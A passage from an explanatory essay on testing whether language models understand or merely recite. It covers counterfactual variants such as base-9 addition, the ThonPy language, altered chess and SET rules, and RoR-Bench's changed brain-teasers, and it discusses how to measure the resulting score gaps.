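A high score on the check with a low score on the variant suggests that the model took in the condition but couldn't do the task under it. *Better Think Thrice* (2026), which proposes a way to train models on changed questions, similarly distinguishes registering a changed premise from inferring its consequences.

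A low score on the check is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues point out that the ThonPy check is itself a small programming problem, so a model may fail it because it programs poorly. They also relied only on intuition to judge which questions were easier. If a model passes the check 80% of the time, we can't tell exactly how much of its trouble with the variant comes from misunderstanding the condition.

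Even a perfect score is ambiguous, since a model might have seen base-9 numbers listed in order. Finding the number after 18 is also the same as adding 1 to it in base 9, so a model that passes by working it out has used the base correctly in a simple case. It lacks the ability to do so twice in a row or with larger digits. The check is useful for catching a model that ignored the instruction, but it doesn't sharply separate taking in a condition from being able to use it.

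### What else can one change?

Tasks with base 9, ThonPy and swapped chess pieces change the rules. A task can also keep the rules and change the premises. If all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, then all corgis are plants. A model has to reach this conclusion even though it contradicts what the model has read about corgis.

In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) took a database of football transfers and made a second version in which they swapped facts such as capitals, stadiums and players' citizenship but kept the structure intact. They asked 214 matched questions about each version, telling the model to use only the tables but not that some of them contradicted the real world. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the gap between the two versions was zero when the answer was in a single table, 10 points when the model had to connect several tables, and 19 points when it also had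 to order or compare records. The simple lookups serve as a sort of comprehension check. They show that the model could read a false capital correctly, even though it could still go wrong when the same kind of fact was one step in a longer chain.

Some changed premises are easy to undo. Wu and colleagues give the example of a logic problem that replaces "dogs" with "headphones". A model could put "dogs" back, recall the familiar problem, and answer without reasoning about headphones. By contrast, they think that working in a new number base or with a new way of counting positions requires understanding the changed condition.

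A changed task can also keep the old rules and use new inputs. *VarBench* (2024) replaces the values in existing test questions, including those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems. On the altered problems, the accuracy of one small model, Zephyr 7B, fell from 33.4% to 14.4%. Such a test detects a model that has memorised particular questions, but not one whose k is stuck at 10, because that model does every base-10 sum correctly.

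The mildest change is to reword a question without changing its answer. *LastingBench* (2025) found notable drops in scores even on equivalent rewordings. It also tested models by keeping the passage the same but changing the question to contradict the original one, so that an answer matching the old answer key is a sign of memory. Rewording tests whether a model ignores changes that don't affect the answer, and on Dellsén's account, understanding also includes knowing what doesn't depend on what.

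The line between these kinds of change is not always clear. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Renaming the characters changes only the wording, while altering what one of them says changes the logic. Making the knights lie and the knaves tell the truth also seems to change only the wording, since swapping the two words back restores the ordinary puzzle. Yet models trained on the puzzles showed significantly more memorisation under this change than under the others. The paper suggests that the models may have a built-in bias towards truthful knights.

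### How big is the gap?

One can report the gap between accuracy on the default task (D) and accuracy on the variant (V) as a difference, D − V, or as a share of the default score, (D − V)/D. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) prefers the share. A model that falls from 80% to 75% and one that falls from 60% to 55% both lose 5 points, but the first loses 6.25% of its score and the second loses 8.33%.

The choice can reverse a ranking. These are Wu and colleagues' results for predicting what a program prints, with models from early 2023 that wrote out their steps:

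| Model | Python | ThonPy | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 48.7 | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0% | 10.6% | 43.4 | 80% |
| Claude | 36.3% | 6.2% | 30.1 | 83% |

GPT-4 lost the most percentage points but the smallest share of its original score. Claude lost the fewest points, but its original score was only 36.3%. On the changed task it scored 6.2%, or seven of 113 questions, and with two more right answers it would have lost a smaller share of its score than GPT-3.5 did.

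One could also compare odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. GPT-4's odds fell by a factor of 8.4, Claude's by 8.6 and GPT-3.5's by 9.9. This gives a third ranking and makes the models look much alike. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, explains that, more generally, two influences that add up on one scale may seem to interact on another.

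Ratios also have faults. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a loss of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a gain of 700%, so a few gains can dominate an average. If the default score is zero and the variant score isn't, the ratio is undefined. Wang and Liu use the difference between the scores instead, and warn that it is most meaningful when a model does reasonably well on the default task.

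The best measure seems to depend on what one wants to know. Under the simple mixture described earlier, the share of default answers that a model remembers is (D − V)/(1 − V), or 65% for GPT-4, 49% for GPT-3.5 and 32% for Claude. These figures depend on the assumptions that the models remember no variants and that everything else is equally hard. A reader who has both D and V can try other assumptions.

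Average scores also hide changes on individual questions. A model might solve 80 out of 100 questions both before and after a change, even though 15 of the original 80 have been replaced by questions it used to fail. The knights and knaves paper therefore uses a consistency ratio, which is the share of the puzzles a model originally solved that it still solves after the change. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic test doesn't allow this, because they drew a separate set of sums for each base.

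### Is changing the base an intervention?

Accounts of understanding as grasping dependence grew out of theories of causation, but they may still apply to number bases, which don't cause anything. Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, considers still requiring explanations to answer what-if questions but letting them use generalisations that hold for mathematical reasons. The carrying rule is one of these. Lina Jansson and Juha Saatsi, in *Explanatory abstractions* (2016), make a similar point about the mother who can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children. She would have succeeded with two fewer or one more, so the explanation still shows what her failure depends on.

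Anyone can choose to write numbers in base 9, and arithmetic then determines the correct digits. The closest parallel in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the layout of Königsberg's bridges.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call this an intervention. The usual view is that interventions reveal only causes. Emmerson (2021), in *A Defence of Manipulationist Noncausal Explanation*, calls this "intervention puritanism" and argues against it. If Crito had knocked the hemlock from Socrates' hand, Xanthippe would not have become a widow. Crito would thereby have intervened on her widowhood, even though Socrates' death didn't cause it. Emmerson limits this "liberal" view to physically possible interventions, and quotes an objection by Alexander Reutlinger and colleagues that in mathematical cases one would have to suppose that mathematical facts were different. The objection doesn't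 seem to apply to changes of base, because switching to base 9 leaves every truth of arithmetic as it was and changes only which of them is relevant.

Wu and colleagues speak of interventions for a more practical reason. In ordinary text, the conditions are correlated with the inputs. Base 16, for example, often appears with colour codes and memory addresses but rarely with shopping bills. An experimenter who sets the base breaks that link, much as assigning drugs by coin flip in a trial breaks the link between a patient's health and the drug they take. On this reading, a model that fails has not robustly learned how the answer depends on the state of the world.

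The experimenter sets the base by changing the prompt, and a prompt can affect a model in more than one way. For ordinary Python, Wu and colleagues ask what the code prints. For ThonPy, they add a long paragraph of description and ten examples. If the prompt's length or oddness alone lowers accuracy, changing the prompt affects the outcome by a second path, as with the patients who recovered because of a placebo effect. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed". One remedy would be to describe ordinary Python at the same length, with its own ten examples.

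Pearl divides causal reasoning into three levels: noticing what goes with what, predicting the result of an action, and working out what would have happened in a particular past case. Vashishtha and colleagues object to the word "counterfactual" for changed tasks, but they still place these tasks on the second level.

### Doing the sum and knowing what would change

Wu and colleagues test how arithmetic depends on the base using only bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 besides the default, base 10. A model that was right only in bases 8 and 16 would resemble Hitchcock and Woodward's example of a law that holds at three heights and fails between them. Drawing a new base at random for each sum would come closer to Hitchcock and Woodward's requirement that a generalisation hold throughout a neighbourhood.

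The test would still differ in a more basic way from Grimm's criterion, which is that someone sees how a change in one thing would lead to a change in another. In the base-9 test, the model is given a base and produces a sum, and the experimenter makes the comparison with base 10. A clerk following written instructions for base 9 could write 100 without having heard of base 10 or knowing that most people would write 89. Of Hills's six abilities, the test is closest to drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. It doesn't require the model to explain anything.

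Other questions about the same sum get at the dependence more directly:

- Would the answer to 27 + 62 look different in base 12? (No.)
- What is the smallest base in which the answer is 89? (Ten.)
- Which sums come out the same in base 9 as in base 10? (Those in which no column reaches nine.)

Someone who adds carelessly might get all of these right, and the clerk might get none.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) goes much further in this direction with a test called WhatIfBench. The model gets a situation and a changed premise, and has to explain in its own words what would follow, tracing a long chain of consequences and filling in the intermediate steps. This is much closer to what the philosophers describe. It is also harder to mark than a sum in base 9, because no formula gives the right answer.

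## What happens when the rules of arithmetic, programming or chess change?

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. Their eleven tasks included adding numbers, running and writing programs, finding the subject and verb of a sentence, placing objects in a room, playing guitar chords and judging chess openings. On most tasks, each model answered once directly and once with step-by-step working.

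Scores fell on nearly every task when the rules changed, sometimes from almost perfect to almost zero, though most stayed better than guessing. Changes to word order caused some of the smallest falls. Working step by step, GPT-4 found the main subject and verb in 76% of ordinary English sentences and in 66% to 70% of rearranged ones, such as those with the verb first and the subject last. Claude did slightly better on the rearranged sentences than on the ordinary ones.

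All four models are now obsolete, so their scores don't describe current models. But the details of how they failed still help show what they had learned.

### Sums in five bases

Each model added 1,000 pairs of two-digit numbers in each base. The table gives the percentage of right answers with step-by-step working, followed in brackets by the percentage without it.

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
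|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.2 (82.3) | 38.6 (23.4) | 98.2 (100) | 56.5 (38.4) | 74.0 (63.0) |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.6 (8.3) | 9.8 (6.6) | 99.0 (100) | 2.7 (3.8) | 17.7 (17.7) |
| Claude 1.3 | 1.4 (22.3) | 0.9 (0.2) | 98.7 (99.8) | 4.0 (6.6) | 6.6 (32.4) |
| PaLM-2 | 1.1 (6.4) | 0.6 (2.2) | 82.2 (98.7) | 0.5 (3.4) | 1.2 (23.4) |

All four models scored above 98% when they answered directly in base 10, so an ordinary addition test would hardly distinguish them. In base 9, GPT-4 scored 23% and the others scored less than 7%.

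GPT-4 mostly followed the change of base. It scored at least 90% in every base on the comprehension check, which requires giving the next number. Claude scored only 47.5% in base 9 and 41% in base 11, so some of its addition errors may have come from not following the change of base.

Working step by step should help a model that calculates, and it did help GPT-4 in bases 9, 11 and 16. In base 8, however, GPT-4 fell from 82% to 60%, and Claude's score in base 16 fell from 32% to 7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may have memorised answers without knowing how to derive them, or the request to think step by step may have led it to treat an easy question as a hard one. Memorisation is plausible for bases 8 and 16 because programmers use them, but it makes GPT-4's improvement in base 16 surprising.

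They also gave GPT-4 longer sums. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10, from 39% to 15% in base 9, and from 74% to 9% in base 16. They attribute the smaller drop in base 10 to memorisation.

That can't be quite right if GPT-4 remembered answers. Under the simple mixture of remembered answers and a general procedure, with base 9 as the variant, it would have had to remember about 81% of the four-digit sums in base 10, or some 65 million. GPT-4 much more likely had a good method for adding with the base fixed at 10 and a poor one for other bases.

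If GPT-4 used a shaky method that made mistakes independently in each column, its accuracy on four-digit sums would be the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums. This nearly holds in base 9, where it scored 38.6% on two digits, which squares to 14.9%, and 14.6% on four. In bases 11 and 16 the squares are 32% and 55%, but GPT-4 scored only 9% on four digits in each. These are the two bases that need letters as digits (A for ten, and so on), which may be why longer sums went so badly in them.

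### What a worked example does

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues put solved sums in front of the question, with the column-by-column working written out. These are GPT-4's scores on two-digit sums:

| Solved examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
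| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

In base 8, one example nearly closed the gap with base 10, and sixteen closed it. In bases 11 and 16, one example made GPT-4 worse, which Wu and colleagues tentatively attribute to the use of letters as digits. With sixteen examples, GPT-4 still scored 11 to 13 points lower in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10.

They conclude that adding more examples probably wouldn't remove the gap, because the gains were levelling off. That conclusion seems a little hasty for base 11, where going from eight examples to sixteen still added 7 points.

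The base 8 result makes the original 60% a doubtful measure of what GPT-4 could do. One solved sum doesn't change a model's weights, so GPT-4 must already have been able to carry at eight. But the example shows the whole procedure, and the model only has to repeat it with other digits. Of the abilities Hills lists, this is closer to following someone else's explanation than to drawing a conclusion unaided. In base 8, GPT-4 could follow an explanation almost perfectly but could draw the conclusion unaided only some of the time.

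### Programs, openings and playing cards

GPT-4 lost less of its accuracy when writing programs in ThonPy, the invented language that counts positions from 1, than when predicting what they print. Wu and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and focused on the 53 whose standard Python solution fails when run as ThonPy. On a single attempt, GPT-4 solved 82.5% of these in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy, while GPT-3.5 solved 68.9% and 25.1%. When GPT-4 had ten attempts at each problem and only one had to work, it solved 93.3% in Python and 64.9% in ThonPy.

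Because Wu and colleagues also report results for all 164 problems, we can estimate roughly how much the longer and odder ThonPy prompt lowered scores by itself. On the other 111 problems, the standard solution works in both languages, so a model could ignore ThonPy's rule and still be right. GPT-4 solved about 90% of them under the Python prompt and 81% under the ThonPy prompt. This loss of about 8 points includes any cases in which GPT-4 needlessly changed a program to fit ThonPy's rule. The loss is much smaller than the 42 points lost on the problems where the rule matters, so the prompt can explain only a small part of that gap.

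The ThonPy scores are harder to interpret for the weaker models. When the models worked step by step, GPT-4 scored 91% on the comprehension check, but Claude scored 37% and GPT-3.5 26%. Claude and GPT-3.5 usually failed even to count from 1 in a short string, so their failures on whole programs are weak evidence of how well they program.

In chess, GPT-4 correctly judged whether 400 short openings were legal 87.8% of the time when the pieces started on their usual squares, and 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops had swapped places. When asked where those pieces now started, it was always right. Its score on the changed board was well above the roughly 12% it would have got by ignoring the swap, but hardly better than guessing. GPT-4 could state the new positions but couldn't reliably use them to work out which moves were legal. The other three models scored between 48% and 60%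 even on the ordinary board, so the small differences between their scores on the two boards don't show flexibility.

SET is a card game in which each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number. Three cards form a set if, for each of these features, they are all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues showed models twelve cards and two members of a set, and asked them to find the third. GPT-4 solved all 100 puzzles. The researchers then changed the rule for numbers, so that exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number. GPT-4 solved 61 puzzles with step-by-step working and 21 without, although its answers were usually correct when it was given three cards and had to check them against the new rule.

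Some of that fall may happen because the new rule is harder to apply, not because it is unfamiliar. Under the ordinary rule, two cards determine the third, so a 1 and a 2 need a 3. Under the new rule, a 1 and a 2 can go with either a 1 or a 2, so a player has to look for two possible cards instead of one.

Another task asked GPT-4 to place objects in a room. A typical prompt describes a kitchen with a fridge on the west side, gives coordinates for each compass direction, and asks for the layout. With the usual coordinates, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in 98% of rooms. When the directions were rotated by 180 degrees, it did so in only 9%, below the 17% expected from guessing. As a comprehension check, the same answer also had to list the new directions, and GPT-4 listed them correctly every time. But it could have copied them from the prompt, so passing the check required very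 little understanding.

### Do commoner variants go better?

Wu and colleagues found that in several tasks, models did better when the changed condition was a more common one, as one would expect if they relied on memory. For example, all four models added better in base 16 than in base 9, although base 9 is closer to base 10.

Guitarists sometimes tune the lowest string down from E to D, which they call drop-D tuning. GPT-4 had to give the finger positions for 120 chords, and it did better in drop-D than in any of the rarer tunings, though only slightly better than in the next best. With step-by-step working, it scored 42.5% in standard tuning, 25.8% (31 chords) in drop-D, and 24.2% (29 chords) when the next string up was a B instead of an A. Changing two strings at once lowered the score to 10%.

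The compass directions give better evidence. Swapping north with south is exactly as complicated as swapping east with west, so comparing the two avoids the usual worry that the changed task was simply harder. Someone who grasped how an object's position depends on the stated directions should find both equally easy. Yet GPT-4 scored 71% after the north-south swap and 23% after the east-west swap. PaLM-2 even improved when north and south were swapped, from 84% to 95%. The vertical axis points up in some drawing programs and down in others, so the training text presumably contains plenty of both, whereas hardly anyone puts east on the left.

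Models that did better under the usual rules also generally did better under the new ones, and chords that were easier for GPT-4 in standard tuning were easier in the other tunings too. Wu and colleagues sensibly conclude that ordinary tests are still informative. The room task is an exception, since GPT-4 scored highest with the usual directions but its score fell the most when they changed, while PaLM-2's fell the least. Wu and colleagues mention earlier research in which larger models relied more on their training text when a task contradicted it.

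### Ordinary rules, strange positions

A test can also keep the rules and make the situation unfamiliar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did this with three classes of 500 positions. The first came from openings that appear in at least 1,000 games in a database of strong players. For the second, they played ten random moves on each side from the starting position and kept positions that were not in the database. For the third, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, producing positions that would almost never arise in a real game.

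The models received each position as a line of text and had to recommend the best move. The table gives the share of answers that broke the rules of chess.

| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

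These figures are for moves written as a starting square and a target square. Pleiss and colleagues also asked for the move in standard chess notation, and the pattern was the same. They tested two other models in that notation, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6% of positions in the three classes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%.

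In one of the random positions, White is in check. GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture with a knight, but both moves were illegal because they left White in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 chose a legal move, but it threw away a winning position.

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence. A *good* move may be harder for anyone to find on a strange board, but the rules that make a move legal are the same everywhere. In Hitchcock and Woodward's terms, the range of invariance of those rules includes every possible position. A player who knows the rules should become slower on a strange board, but not break them more often. Nobody has yet tested people on the random boards, but Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts and novices looked for checks in an unfamiliar notation. Both groups took longer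 than usual but made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

The argument has a weakness, which they report in an appendix. Because the pieces stand on random squares, the player to move is in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the known openings. A player in check may only make moves that end it, so most of the moves the pieces could normally make are illegal, and the same rules become much easier to break. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 21.9% of the random positions with a check, but in only 0.9% of those without. Nearly all of its remaining trouble was with checks, not with how the pieces move.

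Checks don't fully explain the rise in illegal moves for the models that did little reasoning. Even without the positions that have a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rises from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on the random boards.

Claude's 72% rate of illegal moves is also partly an artefact of its limit of 1,024 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On 200 of the 500 random boards, Claude started thinking aloud and ran out of room. Pleiss and colleagues counted these cut-off answers as illegal moves if they contained no legal move, because the prompt had asked for a short answer in a fixed format. Without the cut-off answers, the rate is 54%.

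The chess program Stockfish scored the moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 26 centipawns per legal move in known openings, 292 after random moves and 537 on the random boards. On the random boards, neither it nor the older GPT models chose better moves than a program that picks a legal move at random. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average losses were 9, 70 and 186 centipawns.

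### Does reasoning help most where memory helps least?

On the random boards, GPT-5 with little reasoning made illegal moves almost as often as GPT-4o. With moderate reasoning, its rate of illegal moves fell from 65% to about 12%. Reasoning about the position before answering therefore made far more difference than the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

Pleiss and colleagues, however, conclude that chains of thought work mainly as "amplifiers of memorization". GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens per position in known openings and 17,000 on the random boards, where each token improved its play less. They also point out that reasoning widened the relative gap between familiar and strange positions. If an illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, then with minimal reasoning GPT-5's average loss was about 16 times higher on the random boards than in known openings, and with moderate reasoning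 it was about 25 times higher.

This depends on whether the losses are compared by ratio or by difference. The reported percentages imply that reasoning reduced the average loss from about 51 centipawns to 12 in known openings, and from about 846 to 299 on the random boards. The ratio between the two kinds of position grew, but the difference shrank from nearly 800 centipawns to under 300. Measured by the difference, the same data could support the claim that reasoning helps most where memory helps least.

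A large ratio isn't a reliable sign of recitation. Pleiss and colleagues ran the same positions through Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. It made no illegal moves, yet its average loss ranged from 4 centipawns in one class of positions to 54 in another, nearly a fourteenfold difference. Leela too must have encountered few boards like the random ones in training, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from unfamiliarity and how much from the positions being harder.

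Only GPT-5 at moderate effort did much reasoning. The other results all come from models that answered more or less at once, which is not how people use a reasoning model on a hard problem.

### Base 7 and invented rules

Newer experiments on number bases have included reasoning models. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them addition and multiplication problems in base 10 and base 7, with numbers of one to ten digits. Four were small DeepSeek models, two were from the Qwen family and two were from OpenAI. All were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The prompt included the carrying rule for base 7. Each model attempted every problem 32 times, and the main measure was the share of problems that it never solved.

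Every model solved every base 10 addition problem within 32 attempts, even with ten-digit numbers. Multiplication in base 7 was the hardest of the four combinations of operation and base, and models failed to solve 40% of those problems on average. One DeepSeek model failed to solve 6% of the three-digit multiplications and 74% of the four-digit ones.

Getting one answer right in 32 tries is a generous standard, but it distinguishes problems a model solves unreliably from those it fails every time. The smallest DeepSeek model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32. Such a sum has roughly 600 possible answers, so 32 blind guesses would include the right one about one time in twenty. The model evidently had some way of adding in base 7 but carried it out unreliably. It never solved base-7 multiplications of seven digits or more. Liu and colleagues warn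 that a problem unsolved after 32 attempts may still be solvable. They also limited the length of each answer, so the model may have reached the limit before finishing some long multiplications.

For *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) invented new rules and altered existing ones so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The benchmark has 125 rules, 25 in each of five categories, with ten questions on each rule. Some rules define new mathematical symbols, and others describe ciphers or puzzles. The "counterfactual" category uses the worlds of films, games and television series, where the right answer differs from the real-life one.

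| Category | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| New mathematical symbols | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| New logical rules | 52.4% | 63.2% |
| Ciphers | 42.8% | 82.8% |
| Puzzles | 16.8% | 36.8% |
| Fictional worlds | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| All questions | 58.0% | 72.9% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was one of the company's first reasoning models, so these scores are also somewhat dated. The gains from reasoning were largest for ciphers and puzzles, which require applying a rule many times without a slip, and tiny for new symbols and fictional worlds. The fictional worlds had by far the longest descriptions, at about 4,600 characters on average, and GPT-4o still got 92% of those questions right, though they were multiple choice. It seems that GPT-4o could often take in a new rule easily but had trouble following it through many steps.

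Ma and colleagues have no default task for comparison, so we can't calculate how much changing the rules lowers scores. A score of 37% on the puzzles might mean that models struggle with new rules or only that the puzzles are hard.

Researchers can also use a changed task to ask the model what the answer depends on. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, reused the number-base problems from 2023 and asked newer models to identify the variables, including the one that the experimenter changes. On a scale that penalises both missing and wrong answers, GPT-5 scored 88 out of 100 for that variable in arithmetic and 69 in a task about running programs. Identifying variables is closer to the philosophers' idea of grasping a dependence than adding in base 9 is. It is also more open to dispute, because Yang and colleagues had to judge which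 variables each problem contains.

### Which gaps have closed?

The clearest case is addition in base 8, where GPT-4 in 2023 caught up with its base-10 score after seeing some worked examples. In chess, GPT-4o made twice as many illegal moves after random opening play as in known openings. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made none in either. A gap remained on the random boards, mostly because of checks.

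The gap in base-7 multiplication was still wide in 2026 for open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Liu and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, so their results don't show how large the gap is for those. Neither they nor Ma and colleagues nor Pleiss and colleagues repeated the experiments with ThonPy, swapped knights and bishops, altered guitar tunings or the new SET rule. Judging by how much reasoning improved GPT-5's chess and o1-preview's ciphers, a current reasoning model would probably do far better on all of these than GPT-4 did, but that is a guess based on other tasks.

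## What happens when the premises of a familiar problem change?

A boat that does 15 km/h in still water takes 8 hours to travel downstream from A to B on a river that flows at 3 km/h. How long does the return trip take? The boat travels downstream at 18 km/h, so B is 144 km from A. It returns against the current at 12 km/h, so the trip back takes 12 hours.

Now suppose that the boat *drifted* down to B. It moved only as fast as the river, so B is 24 kilometres away and the return takes 2 hours. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave this version to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The model added the two speeds as before and answered 12 hours.

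One formula covers both cases. Let p be 1 if the boat goes down under its own power and 0 if it drifts:

return time = 8 × (15p + 3) / (15 − 3)

In textbook problems p is nearly always 1, so people don't write it down. o1 also failed when the problem used "floating" instead of "drifting", but it identified the change when the problem used both words. So o1 had the information needed to solve the problem, but one of the words alone wasn't enough to make it use that information.

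### A few changed words

The boat problem comes from RoR-Bench, which has 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese. Seventeen people collected brain-teasers and children's puzzles that leading models solve well, then changed as few words as possible so that each problem looked the same but needed a completely different solution. In one pair, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300 ÷ 130). In the changed version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

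The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over five attempts at each problem. For the last column, the prompt also stated that the problems contained no errors and that the model should follow their literal meaning.

| Model | Original | Changed | Changed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 31.9 |
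| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |

The average drop across all the models Yan and colleagues tested was 52 points. The changed problems don't seem harder in themselves, and the one about two cars driving apart requires no arithmetic.

The people who wrote the changed versions had to alter something besides the numbers, because models already handle new numbers well. A model's method may therefore work for any pair of speeds and still fail when the cars change direction.

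Reasoning hardly helped on the changed problems. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 beat most other models on the original problems, but on the changed ones they did about as well as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered without a long chain of thought. In chess, though, reasoning prevented most of GPT-5's illegal moves on random boards. Perhaps a long chain of thought helps a model carry out a method without slips, but doesn't help if the model has chosen the wrong method in its first sentence. When o1 reasoned about the drifting boat, its visible reasoning began with a plan to calculate the distance and then work backwards, and never returned to how the boat had moved.

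The mistakes were also persistent. On RoR-Bench, o1 failed all five attempts on 57% of the changed problems, so it seems to have been solving the wrong problem fairly consistently. By contrast, the small DeepSeek model that added in base 7 got nearly all of its three-digit sums right when given enough attempts.

A smaller part of the benchmark uses 57 pairs of questions about pictures, many of them famous optical illusions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 91% on the usual questions to 18% on the changed ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 63% to 38%. The OpenAI models with the largest falls were much more likely to identify the illusion in their answers, which helped on the usual questions but hurt on the changed ones.

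### Did the models think it was a misprint?

If a friend asks you when two cars driving apart will meet, you may assume they misspoke and answer the question they probably meant. A model might do the same, which would be sensible in a chatbot whose users make typing errors, but it would have to detect the change to do so.

The instruction in the last column of the table tests this explanation. With it, the average drop from the original scores shrank from 52.0 points to 46.9. The instruction also lowered scores on the original problems by about 3 points, so the gap between the two versions was about 44 points when both included it. For o1, the gap shrank from 56 points to 45. Correcting supposed misprints could therefore explain some of o1's failures, but apparently not most of them.

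The instruction lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems from 82% to 44%. When asked whether a coin game was fair, the model replied that this depended on the definition of "fair" and that it couldn't answer. It had become too literal, which suggests that the instruction did affect how it read the questions.

Worked examples helped more. When the prompt included the original problem with its solution and the instruction to read literally, o1 scored 49% on the changed version. Five other changed problems with their solutions, without the instruction, raised its score to 44%. Both scores were far below its 86% on the original problems.

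Some of the problems are open to dispute. In English, cars "travelling in opposite directions" may be approaching each other, an ambiguity identified in GPT-4.5's output. The Chinese wording, literally "back to back", doesn't have this ambiguity, and o1 still failed an English version in which the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west.

In another problem, four people must cross a river with one swimming ring, which at most two can use at once. Alone, they would take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes, and a pair takes as long as its slower member. In the original puzzle everyone needs the ring, so someone has to keep bringing it back, and the best plan takes 17 minutes. In the changed version only the slowest person can't swim. The question is still how they can all cross within 17 minutes, and the official answer is that two swim while the other two share the ring, which takes 10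 minutes. o1 gave a plan that brings the ring back, and Yan and colleagues regard this as falling for the trap. But the old 17-minute plan breaks none of the new rules and gets everyone across in time, so it is correct, though clumsy.

A model, GPT-4o, also marked the answers, comparing each with the official one and scoring it 1 or 0. Yan and colleagues had to include an emphatic instruction not to question the official answers, because without it GPT-4o produced objections to the problems themselves. A model marking under that instruction will give no credit for a valid solution that the official answer leaves out.

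These faults probably don't account for the main result, because about 80 of the 158 changed problems would have to be faulty to explain a drop of 52 points. The faults matter more for the exact scores and for estimating how people would do. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that brain-teasers often trick people too, but they have no human scores, so we don't know how much people's scores would also drop.

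### Problems without an answer

Thirty-two of the changed problems have no solution. In one, the solver must find a ball of a different weight using an inaccurate balance. No model identified more than 15% of these problems as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 identified 3%. When the prompt contained the instruction to read literally and an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5's rate rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's reached only 11%.

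Nearly every puzzle in a book has an answer, so models may take for granted that a problem can be solved. They also take other usual conditions for granted. The reported scores imply that even without the unsolvable problems, o1 would have scored only about 34% on the changed problems, and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%.

Removing information from a problem can also make it unanswerable. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) starts with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. In a puzzle about Pali, for example, only one phrase contains the word *hoti*, meaning "is". Without that phrase, a solver who relies on the examples can't answer two of the questions.

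Majmudar and Filatova deleted one example from each puzzle. Where possible, they chose an example with a word that was needed for a question and appeared nowhere else. They told three leading models to decline to answer if the information was insufficient. The models rarely declined, and they often gave the right answer anyway.

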